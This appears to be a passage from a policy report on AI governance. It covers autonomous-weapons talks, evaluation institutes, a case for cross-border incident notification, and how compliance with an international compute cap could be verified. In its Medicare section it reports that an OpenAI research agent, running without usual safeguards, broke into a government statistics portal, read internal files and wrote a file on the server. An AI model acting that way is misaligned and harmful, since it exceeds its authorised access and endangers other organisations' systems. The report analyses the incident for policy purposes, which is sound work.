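| A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | No | No |

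The last figure comes from the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), whose list of signatories includes Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Pakistan, Turkey and Ukraine, but not Russia, India or Israel. Only about a third of the countries present signed at the summit, though others joined later. Delegates said that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments hesitate (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, doubts there will be a fourth summit.

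### What the Geneva text covers

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. It has 128 member states and separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft the elements of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding, and on 4 September 2026 the group adopted a text.

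The text covers weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. Before the group adopted the text, its Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record that coverage depends on a system's capability, not its designers' intended purpose, according to a United Nations transcript. He also distinguished targets that people choose from targets that the machine chooses. A missile that officers send after a particular column of tanks does not count as autonomous merely because it steers itself, but a drone ordered to find and destroy any tank in a valley does.

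The text requires enough human judgement and control to comply with the laws of war, and restricts weapons that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and other states insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The group removed references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable and explainable. Removing the reference to predictability is a serious loss for weapons that use AI, because a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will attack cannot judge beforehand whether the attack would be lawful.

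The governments also disagree about what they adopted. Turkey accepted the text on the understanding that the word "must" only describes duties each state already has. Austria wanted the text to become the basis for a treaty. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said each state should decide for itself how humans control its weapons, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The September text gives diplomats a common vocabulary, but it probably does not limit any army's plans.

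It also leaves a gap between the UN's two sets of talks. Neither the Geneva text nor the civilian Dialogue covers software that only recommends targets to an officer, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover it either. The REAIM declaration covers such software, but it is voluntary, and the largest military powers have not signed it.

### One objection is enough

The convention's members decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if any of the 128 states formally objects. A US agency can still write a rule itself if its negotiating committee fails to agree, but nobody in Geneva has that power, so if the talks there fail, every army remains free to continue as before. States that are content with the existing law can simply wait, as the companies could in the American talks on facial recognition.

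The veto also applies to procedure. In November 2024 Russia would approve the rules for the annual meeting only if they restricted observers, so the delegates had to meet informally, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024). The next annual meeting lasted 31 minutes. Russian objections also forced the cancellation of several formal sessions at the five-yearly review conference in November 2026, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

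In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, voted 163 to 5 to call for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*, 2026). Support was about as broad in December 2024, when the Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a milder resolution that only arranged further consultations. The United States voted for that resolution but against the 2026 one.

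Before the conference, Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed opening negotiations. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so after a night of talks the members agreed to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", though Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

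A two-thirds rule would probably have changed the result, because 86 members could then have opened negotiations. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty during the conference. Some of these countries may not belong to the convention.

The consensus rule is defensible because the states most likely to build these weapons attend knowing that nobody can outvote them, and a treaty they refuse to join cannot bind them. Their presence has had some value, since the United States and Russia accepted a definition in September. But the rule gives every state a veto, including any that attends mainly to prevent a treaty.

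### How other weapons treaties escaped the veto

Governments have twice given up on this convention and made a treaty elsewhere. In 1996 its members tightened the rules on landmines but would not ban the weapons. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited willing states to return to Ottawa a year later to sign a ban. They negotiated it in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean border, and withdrew when the others refused. Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions after the convention's 2006 review conference failed to agree on negotiations.

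| | Anti-personnel landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| From first invitation to signing | 14 months | About two years |
| States that signed at the opening | 122, in December 1997 | 94, in December 2008 |
| Main military powers outside | United States, Russia, China | United States, Russia, China |

The landmine treaty changed behaviour even among some governments that stayed outside it. The United States used almost no anti-personnel mines for three decades, and most countries that had produced them stopped. Recorded casualties from mines and explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, but have since risen because of wars in Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine. The treaty has proved fragile. The United States agreed in 2024 to send mines to Ukraine, and five of Russia's neighbours, including Finland and Poland, have since left the treaty.

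A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to enforce through public pressure than the landmine ban. An inspector can recognise a landmine, and a photograph of an injured child shows what it does. Autonomy may depend on a software setting, and a wrecked drone gives little sign of whether a person approved its last attack. Armies also had other ways to do a landmine's job, whereas the leading powers expect autonomy to decide future wars. A treaty without those powers would still bind many countries that buy drones or make drone parts, but it would probably affect American, Russian and Chinese weapons much less than the landmine treaty affected American mines.

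Negotiations could also move to the General Assembly, where opponents of a treaty can take part but cannot veto the text. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked an arms trade treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. Within a week the treaty's supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Any treaty adopted there would still bind only the states that ratify it. The 163 votes of October 2026 would be more than enough to start negotiations in the Assembly, and waiting until 2028 would let opponents delay them for two more years.

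### What the national testing institutes share

Countries cooperate more easily on testing models than on writing treaties. In November 2024 Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it to refer to measurement and evaluation instead of safety. China is not a founding member. Most members are represented by a small public body, such as CAISI in the United States.

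The network has mainly worked to make test results comparable. A slight change in the instructions or the scoring can alter a model's result, so a score from Tokyo may not mean the same thing as one from London. The institutes have therefore run the same tests in parallel. In one exercise they checked whether models' safeguards held in ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu, and in another they tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. Because these tests examine the model itself, the results are useful to both civilian and military buyers.

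The network has no authority over companies or governments, so it cannot require a developer to submit a model or a member to act on a bad result. It also has no duty to pass on warnings about incidents, a gap that would have mattered to Australia in 2026.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal version of an OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal that Services Australia, a government agency, runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It read internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

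Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the next three months from emails tabled in the Australian parliament. A duty to notify across borders would have to settle several points that were left to chance.

| Question | What happened | What a duty could specify |
|---|---|---|
| Which incidents count? | Services Australia rated the impact as low | Any unauthorised entry into a system abroad, even without serious damage |
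| When does the clock start? | OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but reported it on 10 September | A first notice within days of discovery, and a duty to check agents' logs |
| Who receives the notice? | It went to a mailbox for tips from the public, and staff saw it almost 36 hours later | A national contact point with staff on duty day and night |
| Who passes it on? | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email | A list of agencies that the contact point must alert at once |
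| Who tells the public? | An official sought OpenAI's agreement not to publish alone; the prime minister announced the breach on 24 September | A deadline for publication, with delays only to fix the weakness |

The duty would have to fall on the company whose agent broke in. Data-breach laws usually put it on the organisation that suffered the breach, which doesn't help if that organisation hasn't noticed. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the inquiry that Services Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's email. He said OpenAI had wanted to establish more facts first, but had learned it was better to warn people with partial information.

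The threshold is the hardest choice. A rule limited to deaths or very large losses, like the definition of a catastrophe in the US House draft, would have missed this case, even though the case led to a government taskforce and a complaint from the prime minister to Sam Altman. A low threshold would produce many more notices. OpenAI has already informed over 100 organisations worldwide of incidents with its agents. That number seems manageable if each country has staff to separate serious cases from trivial ones. Even a harmless intrusion can reveal a weakness that criminals would use.

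If a reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, the company can avoid the deadline by not looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it reviewed billions of past agent runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Companies should therefore be required to monitor for incidents as well as report them.

Australia could impose some of this alone, and its government is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents. But a national law works poorly against a developer that does no business there. The incident channel planned between the United States and China would not have helped either, since Australia is not part of it. A treaty could require each government to enforce the duty on its own developers and forward their notices.

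Nuclear safety offers a good precedent. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation two days later. By September governments had agreed on a convention that requires a state to notify others "forthwith" of an accident that could spread dangerous radiation across borders. The convention lists the facts a notice must contain and requires contact points that are available at all times. However, it lets states choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. Governments would probably demand the same exception for military AI agents, but a hospital whose network had failed could not tell whether a military or a civilian agent was responsible.

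## Checking compliance with an international limit on AI training

Unlike a duty to report accidents, a limit on training would give each government a reason to cheat and to suspect the others of cheating. Each would therefore insist on ways to verify that the others comply. A cap on computing power is probably the easiest limit to verify, since training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips.

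### What the draft treaties would cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a draft treaty much more detailed than the 2023 proposal. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

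*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement that would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. This limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to give written approval for training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. Companies could keep running the models they already have.

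Any cluster of connected chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Each country would have 120 days to register these clusters.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors observe them. This would reduce surprise without limiting what either country could build. Both agreements would need similar checks, because both require finding out how the chips are being used.

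### When cheating stops paying

Verification can miss some violations and still work, as long as cheating is a bad bet. Suppose a government gains G if it trains a banned model undetected, loses L if the others detect it, and neither gains nor loses if it complies. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. Complying is better when this is less than zero, which means:

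p > G / (G + L)

Suppose cheating brings a gain of G = 10 if it goes undetected and a loss of L = 40 if it is detected. To deter cheating, the chance of detection must exceed 10/50, or 20%. At 15%, cheating would bring an average gain of 2.5, and at 25% an average loss of 2.5.

A government that thinks the winner of the AI race will dominate every other country might put G at 160. With the same L, the required chance rises to 80%. The penalty may also shrink. RAND's game-theoretic study *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* finds that verification becomes less effective as rivals come to believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people at all mental work) is near. There would then be little time left to punish a cheat. If L fell to 10, the required chance would be 94%.

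Experts disagree about how decisive winning would be. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models how the prospect of "wonder weapons" makes the race worse. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear powers will remain vulnerable to each other even after AGI. If he is right, the winner would still have to fear its rival's missiles, so G is smaller than many people in the race assume.

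The danger that secret training poses to the cheating government also lowers G. If secret training carried a 5% chance of a disaster with a loss of 1,000, the expected loss of 50 would reduce G from 160 to 110 and the required chance of detection from 80% to 73%. At a 16% chance of disaster, G would be zero. MIRI considers disaster much more likely than that, so two governments that fully shared its view would have little reason to cheat. They would still need verification, because each might doubt that the other shared that view.

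Such doubts make cheating more tempting. If a government expected to lose 10 by complying while its rival secretly trained, the required chance in the first example would double to 40%.

L, the penalty for cheating, depends on what other countries would do. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, demanded a special inspection in North Korea. North Korea refused, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. MIRI's draft agreement would let members sabotage or bomb data centres as a last resort, but hardly any government would bomb one in the United States or China. If either of them cheated, the most likely penalty is that the other would resume training, which would do little harm to a cheater that was already far ahead.

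### Which checks exist

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three depend on people and could start fairly soon, while the other three need technology that engineers have not yet built or tested thoroughly. The table groups these layers with the physical checks in MIRI's draft.

| Means | What it could show | Readiness |
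|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | Who owns which chips, and where | No international register exists, but sales records could support one |
| Data-centre inspections | Whether the declared chips are there and how operators have connected them | Possible now, with precedents in arms control |
| Satellites and power data | Large buildings, their heat and their electricity supply | In use, but cannot show what the chips compute |
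| Reporting by the chips themselves | What a chip has computed | Research; some security features exist |
| Devices attached to chips | Data passing between chips, or their power use | Research; engineers could add some versions to existing chips |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | Possible now, with uncertain results |

New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Chips already sold are harder to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China despite American export controls.

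A cluster's size determines both how quickly it could break the cap and how easily other countries could find it. These are the draft's estimates for H100s:

| Chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | High |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Fairly high |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Lower, and falling for smaller clusters |
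| 16 | 2 years | Low |

Occasional inspections are too slow for the largest clusters. The draft gives a country 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, known as a challenge inspection, and in that time 10,000 chips could nearly reach the cap. It therefore requires continuous monitoring of declared sites, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants. Inspectors would have longer to catch a frontier-scale training run, because the same 10,000 chips would need about four months to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws.

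A serious flaw in the draft is that a challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of its Executive Council. The initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it.

Chips that report on their own use could make inspections less intrusive. Nvidia announced optional software in December 2025 that helps owners locate their chips, but a chip's location does not reveal what it is computing. Scher and colleagues think that reporting secure enough to resist a capable state might take another two to five years to develop. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around both chip-based reporting and attached devices until research makes substantial progress.

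Whistleblowing requires no new technology. A hidden data centre involves builders, electricians and researchers, any of whom might report it. The draft would offer them and their families asylum. However, a government can undermine this method by choosing loyal staff and threatening the others.

### Checking 300 chips out of a million

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. Suppose a country declares a million chips and misuses 1% of them for a banned training run. There is a 99% chance that a chip picked at random was not misused, so the chance that 300 random chips include no misused ones is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Checking 300 chips would therefore find at least one misused chip with about 95% probability. The result would be almost the same if the country had ten million chips and misused 1% of them. But if it misused only 0.1% of its chips, inspectors would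 have to check about 3,000 for the same probability.

This assumes that inspectors always recognise misuse when they examine a chip, and that the operator cannot stop the banned work just before the inspection. If inspectors recognised misuse only half the time, checking 300 chips would detect it about 78% of the time.

More importantly, inspectors sample only from the declared list, so if the country has hidden 10,000 chips in a warehouse, no sample will include them. Baker and colleagues note that a country that cheats will choose the route least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch misuse at declared sites 95% of the time but find a hidden data centre only 10% of the time, the deterrence condition should use 10%, which is too low to deter cheating even when G is 10 and L is 40.

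### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The IAEA had this problem in Iraq. Its inspectors count nuclear material by weight and compare a plant's records with their own measurements. They aim to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, or of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Either amount is roughly enough for a first bomb. Cameras and seals help between visits, and Scher and colleagues cite more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide.

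Before 1991, inspectors regularly checked the fuel at Iraq's main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, but in practice they looked only at what Iraq declared. Iraq was meanwhile working on enriching uranium for a bomb in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at secret sites elsewhere. The inspectors uncovered the programme with a defector's help, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to let them in.

The IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997 to close this gap. States that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and test dust for traces of nuclear material. But each state chooses whether to join. Iran applied the protocol from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, and stopped both times during disputes over its nuclear programme.

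An AI treaty would need similar access from the start. Enriched uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify years later, but a chip that has trained a banned model looks like any other, so inspectors would need records made during training that the operator could not alter. On the other hand, a secret stock of chips loses much of its value within a few years, so anyone cheating would have to keep smuggling or making new ones.

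### Military data centres

Nuclear safeguards offer little guidance on how to check military sites for AI training. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons, and the IAEA does not inspect their weapons plants. Those states include the United States and China, the two countries that would most need checking under a treaty on AI training.

A military data centre might use thousands of chips to analyse intelligence or run the frontier models that the Pentagon has ordered its forces to adopt. Many of those chips could also train a new model. If the treaty exempted such sites, a government could do its banned training there. But Daley warns that foreign inspectors with full access could learn how much computing power an army can mobilise and where its bottlenecks are.

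MIRI's draft would allow more automated monitoring and fewer foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. This is a reasonable compromise in principle, but reliable automated monitoring does not exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology. Inspections would help at a commercial data centre, but armies would resist them.

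Arms inspectors have sometimes been able to count weapons without learning their secrets. Under the New START treaty of 2010, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles, and the host could cover the warheads to hide their design. For AI, inspectors might check the cables that connect chips. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, so the two countries could agree to link their military chips only with slow cables, which an inspector could check without reading any data. The army could replace the cables between visits, so the inspectors would also need seals and sensors.

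### Better algorithms

A cap on computing power also weakens over time because developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.2 × 10^24 in four years and 4 × 10^23 in five. A country could then train an equivalent model without exceeding the cap.

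The parties could lower the cap each year, but the largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored would also shrink by two-thirds a year, from 16 H100s to less than one H100 after three years. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

Their draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose models, more efficient AI chips, and ways to train a model across scattered sites. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis could continue. A treaty body would decide which restricted research to ban completely and which to allow under supervision, and countries would have to stop people from publishing or teaching banned work.

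This would be much harder to verify than the cap. The draft estimates that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, but a few people with ordinary computers might be able to develop an entirely different approach. A single discovery can also have a large effect. The transformer, the 2017 design that today's language models depend on, reduced the computing power needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

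A cap on training also does not cover some improvements. Daley notes that a model can gain new abilities without another training run if its developer lets it use more computing power for each answer.

### The case against a cap

Some sceptics think a treaty limiting AI training could never satisfy both sides. Daley describes a cycle in which a government that fears spying restricts access, so its rival becomes less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the treaty then use this uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better monitoring can make the problem worse, because AI that detects a banned run can also be used to infer a laboratory's schedule or an army's capacity from the same records.

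The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could estimate how many explosions would go undetected with each number of inspections, but they could not tell politicians how much risk to accept.

Others think a cap would be undesirable even if inspectors could enforce it, because it would delay useful models along with dangerous ones and governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead propose deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, without disrupting American progress.

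The draft's Executive Council is also hard to defend on democratic grounds. The United States and China would decide which other countries could join the council, and the rest would accept limits on their training without a vote. Each council member could veto the treaty body's decisions, so China would have a say in which AI research a university in Canada or Japan could do.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk of authoritarian abuse but think it is greater without a treaty, because a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligent system. This is a strong reply if such a system is likely to arrive soon and would give its owners enough power for such abuse. Otherwise, it hardly justifies banning broad areas of research, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues also accept that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

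### What partial checks could do

The sceptics' arguments are weaker against a narrower agreement. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because the negotiators could not agree how to verify a ban on them. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the atmosphere. An AI agreement could likewise begin with clusters of more than 10,000 chips, which satellites can usually find, and leave smaller ones until inspectors have better methods.

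Several weak checks can also deter cheating when combined. Suppose satellites, sales records and whistleblowers each have an independent 10% chance of exposing a hidden data centre. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27%. This is enough when G is 10 and L is 40, but not when a government thinks winning is decisive and the required chance is 80%. Partial checks would therefore work much better for an agreement that gives early warning of large runs than for a ban on the most valuable ones. Daley also stresses that it is too late to detect a banned run once someone has copied the finished model.

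Countries could prepare for either agreement by learning more about their own AI industries. RAND finds that a state that doesn't know what its own AI companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that it is complying. It recommends domestic licensing, audits, incident reporting and registers of computing power, most of which the United States still lacks at the federal level.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power among research, safety work and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen 2026) argues that the basic version is too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough to show whether a company has slowed its research, but not to enforce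 MIRI's cap, because 6% of a million H100s is 60,000 chips, which could reach 10^24 operations in about five hours.

The two governments could also test verification before they agree on a limit. From 1976, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas for monitoring nuclear explosions, and the test-ban treaty of 1996 used many of them. Trials for AI would have to be much shorter. American and Chinese engineers could start with a small cluster that holds no secrets. One team would hide a banned training run among ordinary work, and the other would try to find it. They would measure how long the search takes and what else the searching team learns.
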